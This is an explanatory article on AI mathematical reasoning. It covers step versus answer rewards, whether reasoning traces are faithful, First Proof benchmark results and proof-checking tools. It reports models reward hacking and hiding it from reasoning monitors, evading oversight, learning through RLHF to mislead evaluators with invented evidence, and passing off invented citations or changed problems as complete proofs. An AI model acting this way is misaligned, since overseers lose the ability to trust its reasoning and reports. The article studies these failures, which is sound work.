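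Gemini's 94% shows that a model can be good at both. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe rapid progress on the basic tasks, but the hardest remain far from solved. They also found that models often write a proof containing a bad inference, then reject the same inference when shown it alone. The models can evidently recognize some of the errors they make, much like the models in the previous section that asserted a false premise but stated the fact correctly when asked.

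### What the reward counts

Training can create this gap, because a reward for the final answer reinforces the whole attempt, including any bad steps. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 attempts at each problem and trained the model on ones that ended in the right answer. For 16/64, an attempt that crosses out the sixes gets 1/4 and can enter the training data, while one that divides top and bottom by 16 but miscopies the result is discarded. Problems such as 13/32, where crossing out the threes gives a wrong answer, would eventually discourage the trick, but only if the training set has enough of them.

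The alternative is to supervise the steps. Uesato and colleagues trained the model on full solutions written by people. They also trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first one's work, on human judgements of individual steps. Raters labelled 9,856 steps across 1,560 solutions. For comparison, the researchers trained another reward model using only final answers. After each step, it predicted whether the attempt would reach the correct answer.

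| Training | How the best of 96 attempts was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from an answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
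| Human solutions, then scores from an answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison. The two models get nearly the same share of answers right, but the one that learned from human solutions reached its correct answers through faulty steps a little over half as often as the other. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact ratio means little.

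The fourth row is surprising because the model's rate of faulty steps fell to 5.5% even though nobody had labelled any steps for it. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model trained on final answers agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it had learned from. A plausible reason is that $g$ is small for this kind of problem. A broken derivation seldom reaches the right whole number, so predicting whether the final answer will be correct is nearly the same as predicting whether the steps are correct, and the second may be easier to learn. The researchers caution that the effect may be specific to the dataset. It would be risky to expect it for yes-or-no questions, and for proofs of a given statement an answer label provides no information.

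Rewarding steps therefore matters most on the problems where it is hardest to do. Few people can follow every line of a research proof the way a rater can follow a grade-school solution.

### True theorems with faulty printed proofs

In research mathematics, a correct result can also rest on a flawed argument, and formal proofs have started to expose such cases. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) is an algebra paper written with a lot of help from AI. Several independent AI reviews had found nothing wrong with its arguments for two of the cases. On 31 July the author asked GPT-5.6-Sol to turn the paper into a formal proof in the language Lean. The next day this work revealed gaps in both arguments. The model then repaired them, and the statements held up.

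Human authors also reach right answers by wrong reasoning. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of a published proof in quantum complexity theory. The printed theorem required a parameter $k$ to be at least $md$, where $m$ and $d$ are two other parameters. But a later stage of the proof uses a bound on how far a random average can stray from its expected value, and that bound needs $k$ to be at least $400\,md$. The mismatch came from a typographical error, and the theorem's final conclusion is unchanged once $k$ is large enough. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) found a reversed inequality in a lemma's proof that had passed refereeing at *Communications in Mathematical Physics*.

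The step-checker can also be the one who is wrong. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a set of ten results that an internal model had proved. One concerns games that two players sharing quantum resources cannot always win, and how fast their chance of winning falls when they must win $n$ copies at once. An early audit objected that a lemma in this proof had its key condition the wrong way round. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recount in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, the condition in the manuscript was

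$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D} P\bigl(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D\bigr) > \delta.$$

The bar over $W_i$ means "not", so the condition is about the average probability of failure in the copies outside a set $D$, given success in the copies inside it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned failure into success. The reviewers' objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and could even have supported a counterexample to it, but that formula was not in the proof. In the terms of the previous section, they had reasoned well from an unsupported premise. Sienicki and Sienicki, who had worked on the audit, withdrew the objection.

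Sienicki and Sienicki report no confirmed substantive error in a main result across 18 assessments of the ten results. But one specialist asked for major revision of Chapter 8, which proves an inequality in geometry, because several analytic passages were too compressed to check independently. The specialist had no counterexample, so Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", the counterpart of ⊥ in the scheme of Yu and colleagues.

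OpenAI also published Lean proofs of the main results of all ten chapters. If the Lean statement of the Chapter 8 theorem matches the printed one, a reader can have very good grounds for accepting the theorem and still not know whether the printed argument is complete.

### Whether the trace records how the model worked

Process faithfulness means that the displayed reasoning matches what determined the answer, whether or not the steps are valid. The model that computed 36 + 59 along two internal paths and then described carrying the 1 gave a valid derivation that was not faithful. If a model really did simplify 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, and its written steps showed this, the derivation would be faithful but invalid.

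Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments that suggest a trace can help a model without recording what the model did. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When the laboratory trained the model only on correct traces, it still sometimes wrote an invalid trace alongside a correct solution. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a written chain of thought, which is consistent with the "Let me think." experiment described earlier. A group from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

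Reflection may also be partly for show. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which passages of reflection mostly confirmed the model's existing answer and rarely changed it.

Kambhampati argues that the extra text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making the model more likely to produce the right answer largely regardless of what the words mean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI strongly disagrees. He maintains that the company's model reasons as a human would, and dismisses some of the critical results, from Apple, as due to a quirk that newer models no longer have. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings from small open models may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. The role of the trace is also likely to vary by task. A model that could answer in one go has little need for its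 trace, whereas one working through a long proof has to keep intermediate results somewhere, and the trace is the obvious place.

Faithfulness can also change during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the training reward without doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures, which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

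Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for words about hacking would have concluded that hacking was declining.

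A model penalized for its reasoning can score better either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. This was only one small run, though, and the rate would probably be different in another.

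Penalizing only a model's output, and not its reasoning trace, may not be enough to keep the trace informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which a model penalized for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists other pressures that could make traces less informative over time, including penalties on length and larger models' weaker reliance on written reasoning. TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

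### A trace as evidence for the answer

Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right can reply that it doesn't matter how the model reached it. Mathematicians rarely publish how they found a proof. They publish an argument that others can check, and readers accept it because each line follows from earlier ones. By the same standard, carrying the 1 proves that 36 + 59 = 95, however the model computed the sum.

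This reply is correct as long as the trace contains everything a checker needs, but it doesn't cover lines in which the model only reports what it did. "I tested every case up to 10,000 and found no exception" supports a conclusion only if the model ran the test, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether it did. Such lines need separate proof, such as a log from the program that ran, because a model can claim to have run a calculation when it didn't, as apparently happened with the cosine calculation.

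The reply also doesn't help with questions about the model itself. When OpenAI's model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, Bubeck pointed to the released chain of thought as a demonstration of how it reasons. Quanta notes that the release was a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The rewriting doesn't weaken the summary as a proof if its steps are valid, but it does make it much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human.

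Even a valid proof can leave out explanation that a specialist wants. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of the quantum games theorem from *Ten Advances*, and OpenAI's proof starts where that work stopped. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that the new proof is correct, partly because there is a Lean version. But OpenAI's reasoning document states the problem and then goes straight to the key construction. Yuen expected that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, and that afterwards it would still be unclear why anyone would have thought to try the approach, or what else it could prove.

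## Why a wrong proof can look right

Yuen could presume that the quantum games theorem was correct partly because a computer had checked a version of the proof. Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the argument, and tidy lemmas, familiar notation and a full bibliography can impress a reader without making the argument sounder. The best evidence of how badly these features can mislead readers comes from First Proof, a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems they have solved but not yet published.

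### Three rounds of First Proof

The first batch, in February 2026, was ten problems from the organisers' own research. Anyone could try them for a week, and nobody formally graded the results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on all ten. Six days after posting the attempts, and with feedback from experts, OpenAI believed that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was wrong.

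The five successes don't show what the model could do alone, because staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry and picked the best of several attempts. The reversal on problem 2 means that OpenAI's own researchers had taken a wrong proof for a probably correct one. The organisers also found some of the solutions they received nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

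For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. The organisers wanted problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a human proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They first tried each candidate problem on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten problems that made the final list.

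Four publicly available systems then had 24 hours to work without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to develop and check an answer: ProofCouncil, from a team led by ETH Zurich; the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles; and Momus, from Princeton. At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. To pass, a solution had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions, meaning fixes so routine that the referee would not have to see them.

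| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil's row adds up to nine because server errors prevented it from answering one problem. The Momus team also reported that technical faults corrupted parts of its run. In all, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The other 22 solutions do not give a general error rate for AI-written proofs, because the organisers looked for problems that would resist a standard approach.

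First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch on 14 October. ProofCouncil, which by then drew on five models from three companies, solved nine of the ten new problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that the academic harness MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) identifies Humanize's base model as Kimi K3, whose weights are public.

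Stronger systems have also settled famous open problems since the second batch, so the failure rates here apply only to the named systems and dates. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* cites the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three-dimensional space, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But famous successes can't replace a test like First Proof. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that people announce successes and not failures, so the success rate is unknown. First Proof also published the failures, with the referees' reasons for rejecting them.

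### The hardest step

A recurring complaint in the second-batch reports is that the AI solutions tended to work through the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and then pass over the hardest step. Some justified that step with "standard arguments", and others cited a paper that does not contain it.

ChatGPT's solution to problem 8, on the border between combinatorics and geometry, is a clear case. The problem required constructing a map and then verifying that it always lands where it should. Before the test, the problem's authors predicted that a good AI system would have a 60–70% chance of finding the map and a 40–50% chance of verifying it correctly. The referees found ChatGPT's writing generally lucid. ChatGPT covered easy material at length but gave only one vague paragraph on the verification, citing important works that had no bearing on the claim.

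Problem 3 is easier to state. Take some biased coins that each land heads with probability $p$, and give them weights that add up to 1. On average, the coins that land heads have a total weight of $p$. For which $p$ is the probability of reaching at least that total always $p$ or more, whatever the weights? With three equal weights and $p = 0.4$, at least two coins must land heads, which happens with probability

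$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352.$$

This is less than 0.4, so $p = 0.4$ fails. The inequality may hold for every $p$ up to 1/3, but the mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only up to $10^{-46}$. They suspected that proving it for the full range might be as hard as proving a conjecture that no one has fully proved in almost 40 years.

The solutions from ChatGPT and UCLA's system claimed more than the human experts had proved, and both were wrong. ChatGPT's solution, which claimed to cover the full range of values, reduced the question to two lemmas and credited both to published work. The reduction appears to be correct, but the cited sources contain neither lemma, and proving even a slightly weaker version of one would settle a form of another open conjecture. UCLA's system relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one. ProofCouncil's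 solution passed, but it proved the inequality only for two families of values, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

In problem 4, ChatGPT presented a "Quoted Theorem" that was practically the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but Guth's paper contains no such statement. Deriving the result from the quoted theorem was trivial, so the proof depended entirely on the false attribution.

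The error in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 was much harder to spot. The problem was whether a system governed by an equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. ChatGPT cited a result as if it applied everywhere, but it applies only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. ChatGPT called this step the "key point" in its solution. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake.

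Careful detail in the routine parts can make an error like this harder to find. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, one of them wrong, and a reader checks ten at random. The chance of checking the wrong step is 20%. If the author adds 50 correct steps to the easy parts, the chance falls to 10%. A reader who misses the error may become more confident in the proof because every step they checked was right.

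A better approach is to start at the step where the difficulty ought to be, although identifying it takes some knowledge of the field. The phrase "by standard arguments" is especially suspect there if the problem is known to have resisted the standard methods, as these problems had. But errors also occur in routine steps. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three came with Lean code.

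A badly written proof can also be correct. UCLA's solution to problem 7 was correct, but one referee called it the worst written of the four and the least like a mathematician's work. Two solutions to problem 6 were accepted as essentially flawless, although one was hard to check line by line and the other lacked the conceptual explanation in the human proof. Three systems solved problem 2 correctly, but they closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two didn't cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background to a different part of the argument, so a journal might have rejected the proofs for plagiarism.

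*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports two researchers' explanations of why no system had solved three of the problems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought these problems were further from the existing literature than the others. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that some attempts lacked one critical and unexpected idea, while others had the right overall approach but could not carry through the details. In both situations, a system can write most of a convincing proof and easily cover the remaining lemma-sized gap with a sentence or a citation.

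### Four ways to hide a gap

The public models that First Proof tried on the first batch of problems failed on nearly all of them, usually with long, well-formatted proofs. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) sorted the failures in that batch into four types, using comments from the mathematicians who had set the problems.

An *invented citation* credits a claim to a paper, lemma or author that does not support it. On problem 5 of the first batch, in algebraic topology, several attempts attributed nonexistent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one appears to cite a made-up paper. A reader can catch this error by looking up the source and, if it exists, reading the relevant part.

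A *smuggled premise* is a substantial claim that the model states as though it were background knowledge, with no citation to look up, and then builds on. Problem 1 concerned a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions. It asked whether shifting every field by a fixed smooth function gives an equivalent distribution, meaning one under which the same events have probability zero. It does not, because the two distributions are "mutually singular", meaning that some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other.

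The model started from the premise that the original distribution is equivalent to a simpler one, called the Gaussian free field, and described this as a "fundamental result". The premise is false in three dimensions, but the reasoning from it to the wrong answer was correct. Coin tosses show how such an equivalence can fail. Any sequence of a thousand tosses could have come from a fair coin or from one that lands heads 60% of the time, but after infinitely many tosses, the long-run share of heads distinguishes the two coins with certainty.

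With a *silently changed problem*, the model solves an easier problem and presents the result as a solution to the original. Problem 3 asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from state to state, with a specified long-run distribution. A non-triviality clause ruled out building the chain directly from that distribution, but the model did so anyway, using the well-known Metropolis–Hastings method. Some attempts also replaced the polynomials in the question with a related family. UCLA's solution to problem 4 in the second batch similarly proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.

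The remaining type is *local steps that may not fit together*. Problem 8 of the first batch was about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces while preserving a geometric property. The model correctly showed how to do this near each corner, but never checked that the adjustments agree where their regions overlap. A Möbius band, a strip of paper joined into a loop with a half twist, shows how something can work on every piece but fail on the whole. Any short piece of the band has two sides, so someone could paint one side red and the other blue. But if they continued around the loop, the red would meet the blue.

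In Yu and colleagues' terms, the invented citation and the smuggled premise are both unsupported premises, and the jump from pieces to the whole is an invalid inference. But if the model silently changes the problem, every line of the proof may be valid. A reader has to compare what the model proved with what the user asked, as with the graph that had gained an extra line.

### An audit of eight proofs

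Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tested whether software could detect the first two types of failure. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than the ones First Proof had tried, write eight proofs for three of the first-batch problems. All eight failed. One tool extracted the 22 citations and searched for matching papers. It found plausible matches for 16 and was inconclusive on the other six, so the audit did not confirm that any citation was invented. However, reading the proofs by hand revealed a smuggled premise in all eight.

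The other tool was designed to find those premises. It first looked for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument". It then sent each matching sentence, with some surrounding text, to a small language model, which checked whether the sentence made a substantial claim that the proof relied on but did not support. The model confirmed five sentences from four of the eight proofs, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee agreed with all five.

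The four proofs it missed contained no telltale phrase at the crucial point. One applied a real formula as if an extra factor in the problem made no difference, when the question was specifically about that factor. To catch this, a checker has to compare the theorem's conditions with the situation in the proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that this check would have caught three of the four.

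Five correct flags out of five is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool whose flags are right only 55% of the time would still get five in a row about once in 20 tries. More importantly, the sample contained no sound proofs, so the audit could not measure how often the tool would wrongly flag one. Mathematicians call many true and properly established results "well-known", and a tool that flagged many of them would be of little use.

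Only one reader did the manual audit behind the count of eight out of eight. The three problems were chosen because the first-batch comments already linked them to invented citations or smuggled premises, so other problems might produce fewer of either.

The lack of confirmed invented sources is weak evidence too. The citation tool accepted a match on an author's surname alone, and in one case it paired a work on number theory with a paper about gravitational waves. It also checked only whether a source existed, so ChatGPT's appeal to Guth's Proposition 9.1 would probably have passed, since Guth's paper is real.

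Banerjee and Bhattacharjee use the audit to argue against relying on retrieval, the usual remedy for invented citations, because a model given the right papers can still make a claim without citing anything. That seems right for these eight proofs. But false citations were common among the stronger systems in the second batch, and retrieval could still help with those if someone also checked that the retrieved paper contained the claim. References had improved by October but were still unreliable. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

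### Learning the form of a proof

Models probably write convincing wrong proofs partly because they learn from finished ones. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts and most of the checking. Its author may have spent a week making sure that a step is standard, but the reader sees only the word "standard". A model trained to predict such text can learn where the word usually appears without learning to do the checking behind it. First Proof cannot confirm this explanation because it did not vary the models' training data.

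The solutions to problem 2 show how closely a model can follow the form of an earlier proof. They reused Schwartz's terms and even the labels B, T, D and H. The result was correct because the old argument could be adapted to the new setting. Problem 10 also had a precedent, a theorem about groups, but its authors had warned that arguments about groups do not always carry over to von Neumann algebras, the objects in the problem. ChatGPT found a workable strategy for this problem too. For the main technical result, though, it cited a paper without showing how to apply it, and a referee said that applying it required significant further argument.

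The instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI supplied a prompt that required "either complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements" and told ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof. Both requirements are reasonable, but a model that lacks the crucial idea can appear to meet them by citing something, and the prompt gave it no way to report failure.

Other systems admitted failure. ProofCouncil stated clearly that it had not proved the main result of problem 4, and its partial argument went beyond the existing literature. The referees rejected its solution, as the rules required, which was the same verdict they gave ChatGPT's solution built on the invented theorem.

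### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, who also ran the birthday test, argue that this kind of scoring encourages hallucination. Most of the influential benchmarks they reviewed gave "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and declining to answer scores 0. A system whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct can expect to score

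$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

which is greater than zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of success makes a guess worthwhile. Ten guesses with a 5% chance each add half a point to the expected total. With a penalty of 1 point, a guess is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the instructions so that a model can decide when to answer.

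The third batch of First Proof adopted a version of this idea. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a problem without a submission. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the five it attempted, while MerLean submitted solutions to all ten and solved four. If every correct solution had scored 1 and every other submission −1, Siege would have finished with 1 point and MerLean with −2. The actual scores were averages that could fall in between, but the example shows how a penalty can reverse the order. MerLean still leads on the number of problems solved, which is the usual headline figure, so a developer who cares mainly about that number still has a reason to submit everything.

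A penalty also works only if the system can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. Every solution that Humanize submitted in the third batch contained major errors, despite the negative scoring. Its developers may not have designed it to decline, or it may not have been able to detect that its proofs were bad. In the second case, a larger penalty would lower its score without making it any better at withholding bad proofs.

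Another objection is that a failed attempt can be more useful than a blank page. ProofCouncil's partial result on problem 4 contained ideas a mathematician might want, and a penalty for incomplete work would have been a reason to withhold them. Benchmarks could avoid this by giving some credit for partial results that the system labels as partial. A wrong proof presented as complete would still lose points.

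The argument also needs something more before it applies to long proofs. A guess at a multiple-choice question may be right a quarter of the time, but a bluffed research proof is almost never valid, so there seems to be little to gain from writing one. The gain is larger if graders sometimes accept an invalid proof. Let $a$ be the probability that they do. Then the chance of acceptance is

$$q = p + (1-p)\,a,$$

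assuming that graders always accept a valid proof. If $p$ is 5% and $a$ is 20%, then $q$ is 24%, and most of that comes from wrong proofs that convinced the grader. A penalty of 1 would still make declining the better choice. If $a$ is 50%, however, $q$ rises to 52.5%, and it pays to submit a proof that has a 95% chance of being wrong.

### Training for approval

Under scoring like this, a system can do better either by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could make a model more convincing when wrong without making it right more often. In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. In the experiment, models answered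 questions about long reading passages and solved programming problems, and human evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that passed the evaluators' own tests. This was an unintended result of rewarding approval from people who could not reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones.

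Those models were from 2024, and the evaluators had only minutes. First Proof's referees were specialists in each problem's field, and they met in person for two days. Results from the third batch also suggest that current mathematical systems are better at solving problems than at pleasing readers. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, yet about a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. Training for human approval would probably have produced better writing if it had been the main influence on these proofs.

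Even experts can mistake a wrong proof for a right one, as OpenAI's researchers did with problem 2 in February. Models can also be far too lenient when reviewing their own work. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, AI workers checked their own mathematical claims and rejected 3 out of 831. A separate AI verifier later re-examined a non-random sample of 206 accepted claims and rejected 20.

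## Checking a derivation

The easiest way to check an answer is to have the model solve the problem again. After many attempts, a system can take the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. It can also treat disagreement among the answers as a warning, as the detector built by Farquhar and colleagues does. Both methods assume that wrong answers vary more across attempts than correct ones do.

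As the number of samples grows, the most common answer is more likely to be the one the model usually gives, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets the correct answer to the counting problem, 233, by using the least common multiple in 60% of its attempts, and uses the product, 6 × 10, in the other 40%. The most common of 11 answers is right about 75% of the time, and the most common of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, a single attempt is right 40% of the time, a vote of 11 about 25%, and a vote of 101 about 2%.

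Solving a problem by a different method is a better check than repeating the same method. Suppose a model has to count the numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are multiples of 6 or 10. It can start with the 166 multiples of 6 and add the multiples of 10 that aren't already counted. Every third multiple of 10 is also a multiple of 6, so 33 of the 100 multiples of 10 are already counted and 67 are new, which gives 166 + 67 = 233. This method doesn't require the least common multiple. A model that always multiplies 6 by 10 to find the least common multiple might get 250 by a method that uses it and 233 by this one. The disagreement would reveal an error, but not where it is. Comparing answers doesn't help check a proof of a given statement, because every attempt ends in the same conclusion.

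### Signs of trouble in a single attempt

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of faulty reasoning in a model's internal activity. A model computes each token in a series of layers, and each layer revises the output of the one before. Normally, only the last layer's output is converted into logits, the raw scores that determine each token's probability. Researchers can apply the same conversion to the layers just before it to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at each of those layers.

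The *reasoning score* measures how far the logits from the model's late layers diverge at each reasoning step. Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching, because the late layers have added little, and a high score as deeper reasoning, because the prediction is still changing. In reasoning hallucinations from the ReTruthQA dataset, they found that the score fluctuated in the early steps and that the model went back to an earlier, flawed step. Their detector uses these patterns and outperformed earlier detectors in several domains. Rewarding deep steps during training also reduced the hallucination rate.

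In the counting problem, the incorrect step from "divisible by 6 and by 10" to "divisible by 60" could well involve little computation, but so could the correct step from "divisible by 3 and by 10" to "divisible by 30", which has the same form. The amount of computation behind a line is therefore at best indirect evidence of whether the line follows. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

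Other detectors need only the text, and typically sample several traces and compare them. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors respond to the reasoning or just to the final answer. They altered the traces in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning alone, so the faulty derivation in the counting problem would still subtract 16 but end in 233. REMOVE deletes the line that states the answer. Neither change repairs the reasoning, so a detector that responds to the reasoning should still work.

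The researchers ran eight detectors on traces from five models and four benchmarks. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so chance is 50%. Under FORCE, a detector that compares exact answers scored 50% everywhere because it had nothing left to compare. A detector based on semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use, also scored 50% everywhere. For one model on graduate-level science questions, RACE, which is supposed to compare reasoning paths, scored 59% under REMOVE but 24% under FORCE, which means it usually rated right responses as more suspicious than wrong ones under FORCE.

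Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector, TRACT, was steadier. It uses surface features such as question marks, hedging words, step lengths and how much vocabulary the sampled traces share. Under FORCE, it scored between 67% and 80% on competition mathematics, but only 45% for one model on an object-tracking task. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't present it as a proof checker, and it would have little to detect in a trace that multiplies 6 by 10 without hedging. The tests also label a response by whether its original answer was right, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right answer, like the one for 16/64, counts as good. Detectors of this kind are probably most useful for deciding which derivations a better checker should examine first.

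### Verifiers trained on individual steps

A step verifier is a model trained to judge each step of a derivation, like the step-trained reward model in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. Human labels are expensive, so Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, made training data by inserting errors into correct solutions. A language model first judged whether a step could contain a certain type of error, such as a miscalculation or a contradiction with an earlier step. It then rewrote the step to include that error.

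The researchers did this for six types of error and trained one verifier for each. A verifier receives the problem and the solution with a marker after every step, and at each marker it estimates the probability that the preceding step contains its type of error. If $s_{t,i}$ is the resulting probability that step $i$ is free of error type $t$, the score for a solution with $L$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{6}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log s_{t,i}.$$

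Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Li and colleagues argue that this does not penalize long solutions, because a correct step gets a probability close to 1 and barely affects the total. This holds only if the probabilities are very close to 1. For a single verifier, a hundred sound steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.13. A ten-step solution with nine perfect steps and one that the verifier considers 80% likely to be wrong would score higher, at 0.2.

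In the main test, Llama-3-70B wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The most common answer was right for 88% of grade-school problems and 48% of competition problems. Using the six verifiers to choose a solution raised this to 94% and 57%. The verifiers were less successful at finding the faulty steps. On planted logical contradictions, the specialised verifier had an F1 score of 0.549, compared with 0.455 for a verifier trained only on right-or-wrong labels. F1 is 1 for a detector that flags exactly the right steps, and misses and false alarms lower it. The models date from 2024, but the contrast makes sense because a verifier choosing an answer only has to rank one sound solution above the others, which it can do without locating any mistakes.

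The 60 would be an awkward case for the six verifiers. The mistake is in the rule. The multiplication, 6 × 10 = 60, is correct, and the result contradicts nothing earlier in the trace. The closest error type is therefore probably a false fact, and general-purpose chat models did better than the trained verifiers on that type.

### Models as graders

A general-purpose model can also grade a whole proof. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, measured how closely such grades agree with experts' grades. They took 272 problems from university textbooks and exams, reworded them, and had five models write a proof for each. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent a total of more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which meant that the logic was complete and only the exposition had small gaps.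 Seven models then graded the same proofs.

The table covers three of the seven. "Flawed" means the experts did not pass the proof, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Share of passed proofs that were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 17% |
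| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 27% |

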